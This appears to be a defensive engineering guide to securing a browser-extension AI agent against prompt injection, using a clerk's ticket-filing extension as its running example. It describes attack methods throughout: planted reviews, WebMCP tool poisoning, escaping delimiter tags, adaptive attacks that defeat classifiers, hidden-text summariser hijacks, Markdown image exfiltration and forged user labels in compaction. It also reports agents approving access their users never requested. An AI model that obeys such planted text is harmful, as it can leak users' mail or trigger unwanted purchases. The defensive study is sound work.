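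A good rule can allow some flows between origins, but it still has to refer to origins. SPIDES uses them to define the trusted list, the reader sets and the target of each action. It also relies on the browser's same-origin policy to isolate frames and page scripts, which the agent's rules don't cover.

### When site owners don't supply labels

SPIDES depends on site owners to label their pages. Zverev and colleagues compare this labeling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 patterns per site to mark all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. But SPIDES also requires owners to specify who may read each private element and to keep all the labels correct as the site changes.

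Without labels, neither setting for the clerk's webmail is safe. If she adds it to the trusted list, every message counts as Trusted and Public, so the model can read a planted instruction without any change to the context's labels. If she leaves it off, the messages count as Untrusted but still Public, so SPIDES treats a click on "Send" as an ordinary transfer of public data. An agent that had read a planted instruction could then forward her mail without asking.

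An origin-based rule may be better for unlabelled sites, since it can at least prevent the agent from copying private mail to another site.

A model could also generate some of the labels. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from a page, so that planted instructions couldn't affect the labels, and had a model identify the untrusted regions from the remaining structure. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Prismata also labels pages automatically. But both methods estimate only who wrote the content, not who may read it.

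### Tools that a web page offers

The tools discussed so far all come from the developer of the agent or extension. WebMCP, a draft standard at W3C, would let web pages offer tools of their own. A shop could offer a checkout tool, for example, so that agents wouldn't have to find the right buttons. The tool's name, description and results would all enter the model's context.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, point out that a page's origin doesn't identify who offered a tool. A shop's own code shares an origin with the advertising and analytics scripts it loads, and the draft lets any of these scripts replace or remove another's tools.

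One defence gives each script an unforgeable credential for the tools it registers. This reduced the success rate from 100% to 0% for attacks that replaced or removed tools. But a malicious script also gets a valid credential for its own tools. When labels based on these credentials were the only defence, 71 of 80 instructions planted in tool descriptions succeeded, compared with 69 without any defence.

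The researchers therefore added a quarantined model that inspects tool descriptions and results before the privileged model receives them. It stopped all 80 attacks through descriptions. Two of the 80 attacks through tool results succeeded, compared with 42 without a defence. In both cases, the tool's name suited the task so well that the privileged model called it before the inspection had finished. Lee, Chang and colleagues recommend a gate that delays every call until the quarantined model has finished inspecting the tools.

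Besides timing, another problem is that this inspection relies on a model's judgement. When the researchers gave an attacker the inspecting model's instructions and feedback on each attempt, 15 of 16 attacks through descriptions got past it. The attacker usually needed only one rewrite, which moved the harmful part into the tool's name.

They also tested what happens when the agent moves to another page after a tool returns an instruction to make a bank transfer. Removing the tool at that point reduced the attack success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the result was still in the conversation history. When the system also invalidated the label on that text, the rate fell to 0%. A label therefore has to last as long as the text stays in the context, even if the page or tool is gone.

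These experiments used a JavaScript imitation of WebMCP and didn't cover attacks by browser extensions. An extension developer can still apply the main lesson by treating the names and descriptions of tools a page offers as page text, and by finishing checks on them before any call runs. The clerk's extension doesn't need such tools and can ignore them.

### The clerk's ticket under each rule

Suppose a customer review on the supplier's page contains an instruction to file the ticket under "reorder". The table compares an ordinary ticket with one that this instruction is meant to influence. For UCM and the first SPIDES row, it assumes the supplier is honest and has labelled the page.

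| Rule | Ordinary ticket | Ticket that the review tries to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin count | Blocked | Blocked |
| Agent Origin Sets alone | Runs | Runs, possibly as "reorder" |
| SOPGuard | Asks the clerk | Asks the clerk in the same words |
| Dual-model pattern, with the category fixed in advance | Runs as "other" | Runs as "other", but the review can change the body |
| UCM | Runs, with a summary of the supplier's own text | Runs, and as "reorder" if the agent relied on a false answer about the review |
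| SPIDES, supplier on the trusted list | Runs, with a summary of the supplier's own text | Asks the clerk if the ticket draws on the review |
| SPIDES, supplier not on the list | Asks the clerk | Asks the clerk |

SOPGuard's pop-up wouldn't help the clerk much. It would notify her that text from the supplier's site is about to enter the ticket system, which is what she asked for, so she would probably approve it. SPIDES is more selective if the supplier has labelled its page, but without labels, which many of her suppliers may never add, it would prompt her about every ticket.

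Her developer can do better with a rule for this one tool, in the style of CaMeL's policies. Only the category "reorder" starts a purchase, so the clerk should choose that category herself. The side panel can have a menu for it, which the model can't change:

```js
function decide(call, clerkChoice) {
  if (call.name !== "create_ticket") return "block";
  if (call.args.category !== "reorder") return "run";
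  return clerkChoice === "reorder" ? "run" : "ask";
}
```

The function blocks every tool except `create_ticket`. It allows a reorder ticket only if the clerk selected "reorder" in the menu for this request, and otherwise the extension asks her. It allows any ticket in the other four categories, so a planted review can at worst put a ticket in the wrong category among those four.

This rule needs no labels from the supplier and works even if the supplier is malicious. The clerk has to make one extra click when she wants to reorder something. But the rule relies on the developer's knowledge of the ticket system, and a colleague could add an automatic rule for "complaint" tickets next month. It also leaves the ticket's body unprotected, and the ticket system will store that text without a label showing that it came from a supplier's page.

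## Checking actions with a second model and asking the user

The rule for `create_ticket` works because the clerk's developer knows exactly what that tool does. An extension with a general `click` tool, which works on sites its developer has never seen, can't have a rule like that for every action. Its developer has to add checks that rely on judgement, either a model's or the user's. These checks lower the share of attacks that succeed but can't guarantee that any particular attack will fail, so they can only supplement the limits on permissions and tools.

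### Marking the page text

Spotlighting is the check that uses the fewest resources. It means marking untrusted text and telling the model in its standing instructions to treat that text as data. Chrome for Developers compares two ways to do it.

Delimiting wraps the text in tags such as `<untrusted>`. It uses few tokens and is easy to read while debugging, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the page, as Lee and colleagues did with BrowserOS. Chrome for Developers considers delimiting appropriate only where the risk is low.

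Base64 encoding rewrites the text in an alphabet of 64 characters, so that "reorder" becomes `cmVvcmRlcg==`. The page's author can't close a tag from inside the encoded text, because the code encodes their tags too. The guidance recommends this method for high-risk uses. The encoded text is about a third longer, since every three bytes become four characters. The guidance also estimates about a third more tokens, which is probably too low, because a model's vocabulary contains whole English words but few fragments of base64.

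Encoding protects only the boundary. The model still decodes the text and reads any instructions in it, and the guidance's sample wording only tells the model not to follow them. Both methods therefore depend on the model complying.

The same guidance, published in June 2026, divides guardrails into deterministic ones, which it calls "precisely reproducible", and probabilistic ones, which rely on a language model. Its deterministic list includes a token limit, which is deterministic because code rejects any tool result that is too long. The list also includes acknowledging the `untrustedContentHint`, a mark on a WebMCP tool that warns of untrusted content in the tool's output. This belongs with the probabilistic guardrails, because the developer acknowledges the hint by adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions and spotlighting the output, which works only if the model complies.

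The developer could also handle the hint deterministically, by having the enforcement code read it and require approval for whatever the agent does next. The developer couldn't conclude anything from a missing hint, though, because the site that offers the tool also decides whether to set it.

### Looking for planted instructions

An injection classifier is a model that checks text for planted instructions before the agent's model reads it. Chrome for Developers suggests running one, such as Google Cloud's Model Armor, on page text and tool descriptions before any tool runs, and again on each tool's output. If the classifier finds a planted instruction in the output, the agent receives an error instead of the text.

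Chrome's own agent runs its classifier at the same time as the planning model and blocks the resulting action if the classifier flags a problem. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything.

Many planted instructions look ordinary. A supplier's page might say "please mark repeat purchases as reorders", which could be helpful advice to customers or an attempt to trigger a purchase request. The classifier receives the sentence without the clerk's request or any information about what her company's ticket system does with reorders. A classifier strict enough to catch that sentence will also block legitimate pages.

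### A critic that doesn't read the page

Chrome's User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that checks whether an action proposed by the planning model serves the user's goal. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, it gives the planning model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

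Text on a page can't reach this critic directly, which is an advantage over a classifier. But the planning model writes its proposal after reading the page, so the page's author may still influence the details that the critic receives. In the clerk's case, the developer would have to decide whether to show the critic the ticket's body. Showing it would expose the critic to text that a stranger may have shaped, but withholding it would prevent the critic from detecting private data in the body.

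The critic also has less information. It would receive her instruction, "summarise this page and file it", and a proposed ticket in the category "reorder", which the instruction doesn't rule out. It would probably veto an attempt to open her webmail, because a summary doesn't require it. Critics are therefore better at stopping actions unrelated to the task than bad choices within it.

Berschadski (2026) tells Google's business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent. Parker calls the critic an extra layer of defence. Neither author gives measurements, so Parker's weaker claim is easier to accept.

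### What a second model achieved on 100 tasks

Lee and colleagues added a check of this kind to BrowserOS and Nanobrowser and tested each product on 100 tasks sampled from WebArena.

The guardrail has two parts. First, the planner, which sets the next subtask, no longer receives page text. Second, another model checks each of the navigator's actions before it runs, comparing it with the user's instruction, the current plan and the earlier actions. This model allows or blocks the action and gives a risk score with a short reason.

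| Product | Attack success without the guardrail | Attack success with it | Task success without it | Task success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% | 0% | 27% | 29% |

BrowserOS completed 14 tasks, down from 20. The researchers describe this loss of six percentage points as modest, though it is nearly a third of the tasks BrowserOS had completed before. They attribute the loss to the planner, which can no longer see the page. The planner could still plan a search for "usb wifi", for example, but not a request to open a trending post in a forum and subscribe to it.

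Nanobrowser's planner had never received page text, so withholding that text could not hurt its performance. Nanobrowser's two extra successes are probably due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the second model blocked no legitimate actions, but with only 100 tasks, chance could also hide a few wrongful blocks.

In BrowserOS, most of the protection came from keeping page text away from the planner. After that change, the navigator attempted only 15 of the 100 planted actions, and the second model blocked all 15. In Nanobrowser, the whole drop from 52% came from the second model.

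The attacks were fairly easy to recognise. Each called for a single action, opening a web address. In one published example, the user asked the agent to edit a forum post, but it tried to open a login page on an unrelated site. The researchers adapted the planted text to BrowserOS's tags but not to the second model.

An attacker targeting the second model might be able to influence it in two ways. The second model reads the navigator's stated reason for each action, and page text can influence that reason. In the forum example, the reason was a false claim about company security policy, but the second model still blocked the action. The second model also trusts earlier actions because it has already checked them, so one wrongly approved action could help justify the next. A developer can prevent the first kind of influence by not passing the navigator's reason to the second model.

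### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Some were meant to stop planted instructions and others to stop users from getting a model to break its rules. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

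Spotlighting with delimiters let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adapted ones. Model Armor let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the most resistant of the four classifiers let through 71%. Training a model on known attacks, as Google does with Gemini, didn't generalise well either. The attack success rate against one model trained this way rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks were adapted.

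These attackers could make many attempts, and the search program that attacked the classifiers saw a score for each one. Someone who plants a review on a supplier's page lacks these advantages. But anyone can install an extension from a public store and practise on their own copy, so its developer shouldn't rely on the attacker's ignorance. In a subset of the tests, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

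The results apply to critics only by analogy, because none of the 12 defences was a critic shielded from the page. The nearest was MELON, which runs the model a second time with a harmless task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Adapted attacks succeeded against it in 76% of cases, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. But MELON's second run reads the untrusted text, as did the inspecting model that adapted attacks defeated in the WebMCP tests. A shielded critic should be harder to deceive, because the attacker can reach it only through the proposed action. However, Lee and colleagues' 0% comes from attacks that were not designed to deceive the critic.

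A rule in code, such as the label check in SPIDES, doesn't have this weakness, because planted text can't change how the rule is applied. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which is reason enough for the clerk's developer to run one, as long as nothing else depends on it.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

The model's own resistance to attacks is a further defence, and some developers now publish figures for it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes a test of browser use in 110 environments. Each environment contained an attack that the model was certain to encounter, and the attacker had 10 attempts per environment.

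The models ran in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, first without safeguards and then in "auto mode", which adds one classifier for incoming text and another for outgoing tool calls.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Environments with a success, safeguards off | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
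| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, which is a good result, but the attacks weren't adapted to the models in the table. Anthropic reused attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An extension developer who calls the model directly may also not get auto mode's protection, in which case the columns with safeguards off apply.

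According to the card, an older model also answers requests that a classifier for cybersecurity or biology topics blocks. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came through such a substitute. Developers should therefore find out which model answers, because tests of the model they chose may not apply to the substitute.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was based on an earlier result in which no injection attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The headline goes too far, because Opus 5's results vary widely with the test, as the table shows. All the figures except the one for July come from the September card and are for the model without safeguards against injection.

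| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts allowed | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | 10 per environment | Developed against an older model | 2.09% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | Fixed set | 2.0% chance of at least one |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | 15 | Larger fixed set | 4.8% chance of at least one |
| Coding, first attacker | 200 per scenario | Trained on the test scenarios | 2.68% of attempts |
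| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Trained for longer on more varied attacks | 90.93% of attempts |

The July figure is from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan, a security company, builds its benchmark from attacks that worked in public competitions. By September, it had added more scenarios and attacks to the benchmark.

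The two coding tests are the most revealing because they used the same 40 scenarios. A better attacker raised the success rate from under 3% to over 90%, and still succeeded 18.21% of the time with Anthropic's classifier for incoming text switched on. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and not a realistic threat, since the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. The tests also involved coding agents, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over to browser use. Still, the comparison shows that a low success rate can result from a weak attacker as well as from a resistant model.

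The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

On the September benchmark, a single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time. The formula gives 5.8% for 15 attempts, close to the measured 4.8%. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Opus 4.6, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attackers can easily make many attempts by sending the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes.

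Other developers' models did worse on the September benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the figures. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and has no separate category for browser agents.

Researchers at the University of Washington tested finished browsers early in 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of the seven products, planted text on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. This is a count of vulnerable products, not a success rate, so it can't be compared with the figures above. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

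### Which actions need approval

If models and classifiers sometimes fail, the user can be the last check before a consequential action. Chrome's agent asks for confirmation at three points, according to Parker:

- before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites
- before it signs in to a site with Google Password Manager, whose passwords the model can't read directly
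- before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action

Code can reliably enforce the first, because it only has to look up the site in a list. The third is harder to enforce, because something has to recognise that a particular click is consequential. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" in such cases, but Berschadski states that Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalising a contract or sending a mass e-mail. A reviewer should plan around Parker's weaker claim.

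Chrome also shows a log of the agent's steps, and the user can stop the task at any time. This helps a user who is watching, but a log entry for a completed payment appears too late to prevent it.

Chrome for Developers recommends assuming that every tool a web page offers changes something unless the tool's description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. That exception is risky because the page supplies both the description and the hint, and the same guidance warns of malicious tool definitions. The enforcement code should keep its own list of harmless tools.

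An extension with narrow tools can use the simpler rule of asking the user to approve any consequential action if the model could have chosen some part of it after reading untrusted text. The clerk's rule for reorder tickets works this way.

### What the prompt has to show

A prompt such as "Allow the assistant to continue?" gives the user nothing to judge. To decide, she needs to know where the data is going, what it is and where it came from. For a reorder ticket that the clerk didn't ask for, the prompt would contain the following:

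| | What the clerk sees | Where the code gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | A new ticket at `tickets.example.com`, which will send a purchase request to the supplier's address | The fixed address of the ticket system and the company's list of suppliers |
| Data | The category "reorder" and the full body of the ticket | The tool call |
| Source | The addresses of the pages the model has read | The background script's own record |

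The destination includes the purchase request so that the clerk knows she is about to place an order. She might not realise this from a prompt that mentioned only the ticket system, even though it would be accurate.

Enforcement code should write this prompt, not the model. A model that has read a planted instruction might describe the order as a routine update. The code also has to make sure that the approved action is the one that runs:

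```js
async function askClerk(call, contact, sources) {
  const ticket = structuredClone(call.args);
  const approved = await showInPanel({
    destination: `tickets.example.com, then ${contact}`,
    data: ticket,
    source: sources
  });
  if (approved) await fileTicket(ticket, contact);
}
```

The first line of the function copies the category and body so that nothing can change them while the clerk is reading. `showInPanel` displays the details as plain text in the side panel and waits for her answer. If she approves, the last line files that copy once.

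### Keeping the button away from the agent

A browser agent can click an approval button on a web page just as it can click any other button. Hossen (2026) found in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that browser agents approved access their users had never requested, and that a check at the service prevented this much more reliably than an instruction to the model.

The extension should therefore ask for the clerk's approval in the side panel, where a tool that clicks on pages can't give it, and check the sender of the approval as it does for her instructions. An agent that controls the whole desktop could also click in the panel, so it would need approval from a separate device, such as the user's phone.

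The ticket system could add its own check by excluding the category "reorder" from its ten-minute token unless the clerk had selected it before the model read anything. It would then reject an unwanted reorder even if the model, the critic and the extension's code had all let it through. Whoever runs the ticket system would have to cooperate, but a company that built the extension for its own staff may well be able to arrange that.

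### Approving by habit

All this assumes that the user reads the prompt. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often people approve a harmful action, and the tests of SPIDES assumed a user who always judges correctly. These sources therefore don't show how much, if at all, user approval reduces attacks.

SPIDES needed 1.84 approvals per task. At that rate, a clerk who files 40 tickets a day would see about 74 prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, and she probably wouldn't read the later ones carefully.

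A developer can reduce prompts by asking only when the answer could matter. Under the clerk's rule, prompts should be rare, and each one gives her a specific reason to be suspicious, since she didn't select "reorder". The developer can also make refusing easy with a button that files the same ticket under "other", so she doesn't have to choose between approving an order and losing her work.

Even a careful clerk can't check everything the prompt shows. She can spot a wrong category or an unfamiliar supplier address, but to check the body of the ticket she would have to read the supplier's page, which is the work she wanted the summary to save her. Her approval authorizes the ticket but doesn't mean that anyone has checked what it says.

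## What goes wrong when model output is copied into another system

When the clerk's extension files a ticket, the ticket system stores a category, a body and an author. If the request uses her ordinary login, the system records her as the author. The background script's record of the pages the model had read stays in the browser, along with any labels the script kept. A colleague who later opens the ticket sees a paragraph that a trusted member of staff appears to have written, and any program that reads the ticket receives the same text and author.

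The same happens when she copies the summary from the side panel into an e-mail or a spreadsheet, except that the text passes through no enforcement code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that modify themselves, uses the term "provenance loss" for the disappearance of information about a text's source, contributor or derivation. Even if every word of the claim survives, a later reader can't tell from the wording whether the clerk decided it, the model inferred it or a stranger wrote it on a page.

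### Why rewriting doesn't clean the text

A summary can repeat a harmful instruction from the page, even though a model has rewritten all of the text. A good summary of a troubleshooting page lists the steps on that page, and the model can't reliably separate the steps the site's owner wrote from one that a commenter added. A translation is supposed to keep every instruction, including harmful ones. An extraction may be worse, because it can reduce a suspicious paragraph to a bank account number, without the text that made it suspicious.

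When a model rewrites text, it can also remove the phrases that a filter looks for. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, ran such a filter on notes that a model had written from planted content. The model had dropped the suspicious wording but kept the request, and in one set of 30 attacks, 28 succeeded with the filter and 28 without it.

Some attacks contain no instructions. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint altered an AI summary by forging content in an e-mail thread, without hidden text or anything resembling a command. If a message claims that a supplier's bank details have changed, a summariser working normally may write "the supplier's bank details have changed", which presents a stranger's claim as fact.

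### Semantic laundering

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call the general fault semantic laundering. They write 𝒯(*t*) for the set of restrictions attached to a text *t*, and *φ* for a model's summary, paraphrase or translation of it. Laundering occurs when

𝒯(*φ*(*t*)) ⊂ 𝒯(*t*)

When a model rewrites text, the output can carry fewer restrictions than the input even though the meaning is still there. In one example, an internal log entry reads "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", where Titan is the secret name of a project under a confidentiality agreement. One model rewrites it as "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project", and another as "Improved login security". A system that finds secrets by looking for the word "Titan" no longer restricts the sentence, so a marketing agent may send it to customers.

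A keyword check would pass the last version, which may be safe to publish, but it would also pass one that revealed the secret in other words. Wu and Gong therefore attach restrictions to the source and keep them through every rewrite, accepting that this will sometimes block harmless text.

In the clerk's case, the missing restriction concerns trust more than secrecy. The page text should carry the restriction "a stranger may have written this, so it must not start a purchase", but the ticket doesn't include it.

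*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for a claim that gains standing by passing through a trusted interface, with no new evidence. Suppose an agent asks a "risk expert" tool for an assessment, and the tool is another language model. Many agent frameworks store its answer the same way they store a database reading. The paper proposes that the framework record what kind of tool produced each result and never treat a model's output as an observation. The paper makes an argument about architecture and reports no measurements, but the distinction fits the ticket well. The ticket is evidence that a model wrote a summary, but it is little evidence that the supplier's claims are true.

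### Laundering in an agent's memory

Xu and colleagues measured this effect in agents that keep notes between tasks. In the first task of each test, the agent read an attacker-controlled web page, e-mail or tool result, and a model condensed it into a note. In a later task, the agent retrieved the note and could act on it.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the later task included a high-risk action that the user hadn't authorised. They also measured how often the note presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation, which they call the laundering rate.

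In one setting, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the notes, and the tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, Slack and office tools. The attack success rate was 0.083 (about 8 of 96 cases), and the laundering rate was 0.990 (about 95 of 96).

Every attack in this setting succeeded when the agent stored the raw text. Storing a summary cut attack success by more than nine tenths, but that measure does not capture all of the danger. Nearly every summary misstated where its content came from, and the harm depended on what the agent did with it later. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the notes for AgentDojo tasks, attack success was 0.490.

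The study also tested parts of the defence separately:

| Defence | Attack success, synthetic tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | Attack success, synthetic tasks, Llama3-8B | Attack success, AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Filtering by source after summarising | 86.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Readable source notes, no check before acting | 96.7% | 100% | 21.9% |
| Stored source records and a check before acting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

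Filtering afterwards changed nothing, because the notes no longer showed where their content came from. Adding readable remarks about the source didn't help either, because the agent could read them and still act. Checking actions before they ran, without reliable source records, stopped every attack. On the synthetic tasks, this check also blocked every legitimate action, because it couldn't tell which ones the user had confirmed.

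In the full defence, the platform stores each note's source in fields that the summarising model can't change. A claim drawn from several sources gets no more authority than the least trusted of them:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority(source₁), …, authority(sourceₙ))

Before an action runs, ordinary code finds the notes that supplied its details, such as the recipient or the account, and compares the lowest authority among those notes with the authority the action requires. A search requires very little, but a purchase, an e-mail or a password change requires a recorded confirmation from the user for the same target. Planted text containing the words "user-confirmed" has no effect on the check.

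The 0% depends on correct records, as it did with SPIDES. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When they deleted 20% of the source records, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate actions.

### How far the result applies to copied summaries

Page summaries should lose track of sources in the same way as memory notes, since the same operation produces both. The figure of 0.990 shouldn't carry over, because the notes came from a prompt for helpful memories that included no instruction to track sources, and it is easy to leave out the source in a note about the user's habits. A page summary often begins with something like "the supplier offers", which preserves at least some attribution.

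But the ticket system puts the clerk's name on the whole ticket body, whatever its wording. How often a person or program then acts on such a ticket is unknown. The closest parallels are memory shared between organisations and authority passing from one agent to another, but Xu and colleagues state that their tests don't fully cover either.

The repair is also harder to apply to the ticket system, which belongs to someone else and has to receive the source record from the extension. In the memory study, one platform both stored the note and checked the action. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attacker passed false data through a tool that the agent trusted. Attack success returned to 100% when the data inherited the tool's trust, and was 0% when the data kept the low trust of its original source. In the ticket example, the clerk's account corresponds to the trusted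 tool. The paper calls tracking the original source a hard requirement but leaves it to future work.

Distrusting a source lowers accuracy when the source is right. In the same paper, average accuracy on tests with contradictory information fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came through a low-trust channel. A ticket system that distrusted every summary would similarly ignore a supplier's genuine notice that a product is unsafe.

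### Sending the source with the text

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that code label a text's origin by the channel it arrived on, never by its content, because an attacker can write anything in the text but can't choose the channel. A summary of untrusted text is also untrusted, and agreement among several untrusted texts doesn't make their content trusted.

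The clerk's extension already has a suitable channel. If it files tickets with the ten-minute token instead of her login cookie, the ticket system can recognise every such ticket as the extension's work. It can then store a record like this:

```json
{
  "category": "quote",
  "body": "The supplier offers 500 units at the old price.",
  "filed_for": "clerk",
  "body_written_by": "model",
  "sources": ["https://supplier.example"]
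}
```

The model supplies only the category and the body. The background script adds the source addresses from its own record, and the ticket system fills in the remaining fields after checking the token. A program that reads the ticket can check `body_written_by` before acting, whereas it couldn't reliably check for a sentence such as "AI summary" inside the body.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that gives each new memory a trust level. One of its rules would also suit tickets. A caller may mark its text as less trusted than the caller itself, but never as more trusted. The paper also warns that this label records the channel the text came through, not whether the text is accurate.

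These protections don't help when the clerk pastes a summary by hand. The ticket system then receives the text through her keyboard and login, the most trusted channel, and labels it as hers. Removing the extension's clipboard permissions made this more likely, because it left her to copy summaries herself. The panel's "file" button is therefore safer than copying for text that will go into the ticket system.

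What the text can do after it arrives depends on who or what reads it.

### A person who follows the text

People read summaries to avoid reading the original, so they have nothing to check a false statement against. Gibney tested this at Forcepoint in August 2026 (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). He built an Outlook add-in that sent each e-mail to a language model and displayed a summary. He then wrote two versions of an invoice e-mail that looked almost identical on screen, one of which contained an instruction in invisible text.

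The add-in summarised each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered e-mail gave a false date and a false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. They left out the real deadline and the contact's name, which all ten summaries of the clean e-mail included. None of the altered e-mail's summaries mentioned that it contained conflicting information.

Gibney acknowledges that he tested only one message on one model, with no safeguards. He also set the model's randomness to its minimum, so the ten runs were closer to one result repeated than to ten separate trials. They show that the attack works reliably on this e-mail, but not how many other e-mails it would work on.

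IT Brew (2025) described hidden text that made Gemini add a false warning with a fake support number to an e-mail summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that by October 2026 the e-mail security company Barracuda had found a phishing campaign that combined an attachment for the human reader with hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

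Gibney's main fix is to give the model only the text that the user can see. An extension can partly do this by reading a page's `innerText`, which omits elements hidden with `display: none` but still includes white or zero-size text. Gibney's fix wouldn't stop the forged e-mail thread, because all of its text was visible.

The summariser should therefore also show the original sentence beside any important amount, date, account number or telephone number. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. This approval only helps if the approver checks the original or calls a known number, since someone who only rereads the summary will see the same false figure.

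### A format that runs or fetches something

Text that is harmless in the side panel can trigger actions when it is copied into another program. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of AI risks from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, covers applications that pass model output to other components without enough checking. Anyone who can influence the model's input then has indirect access to what those components can do.

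| Destination | What the program may do with the text | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Run a script in it | Encode it for HTML, or insert it as plain text |
| Markdown viewer | Fetch an image from any address in it | Block images from outside servers |
| Spreadsheet | Treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula | Store the cell as text |
| Terminal | Run it as a command | Never send model output to a terminal automatically |
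| Database | Run it as part of a query | Pass it as a separate value, using a parameterised query |

No single clean-up step in the extension can cover all of these cases. Encoding that makes text safe in a web page does not protect a spreadsheet, and the extension may have no information about where a colleague will paste a ticket next. OWASP therefore recommends encoding output for the place where it will be used, which leaves most of the work to the receiving system.

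Images in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, are easy to overlook because they load without a click. Xcitium's *ChatGPT Vulnerability* describes an attack disclosed in May 2026 in which planted text put image links into ChatGPT's responses. Displaying a response contacted the attacker's server and revealed the reader's IP address, browser and time of access. If the ticket system displays Markdown, a colleague's browser would fetch the image when he opens the ticket, and the rules in the clerk's extension would not apply there. The image address could also contain private text from the model's context.

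When the other system is a terminal, a person often does the copying. In a common trick called ClickFix, attackers use a fake error page or CAPTCHA to persuade visitors to run a command on their own computer. In simulations for Forcepoint's *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors*, the same web page produced one harmless summary and another that contained embedded commands, depending on how much hidden text the model processed. Forcepoint gives no success rate, so the simulations show only that this can happen. But a reviewer who gets one clean summary of a page can't assume the next will be clean.

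A summariser can reduce this risk by leaving commands out of its summaries and linking to the page instead. That makes it less useful to programmers, who may want the commands. For them, the panel can quote each command with its source address and without a button to run it.

### An AI agent that reads the record

Kumar points out in *PromptSpy* that other AI systems, such as e-mail assistants and summarisers, now often process AI-written text. An agent that works through the ticket queue may receive the clerk's ticket as a request from staff. A sentence planted on the supplier's page then reaches a model with different tools and permissions, and it now appears to come from a more trusted source.

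*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examines how outside text can be mistaken for the user's words inside coding agents. An agent that runs for a long time fills its context, so its software has a model summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. The conversation starts as separate messages, each with a field identifying the sender, but some products flatten these into one string with a written label before each message. These products don't neutralise similar labels in the files and web pages the agent has read, so an attacker can write a line that looks like a message from the user.

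Five products that flatten messages, including Cline and OpenHands, recorded a forged approval in the summary as the user's own in 87% to 100% of tests. This never happened in four products, including Codex and Gemini CLI, that keep the sender in a separate field. Their summaries often still included the forged text, but attributed it to a document the agent had read.

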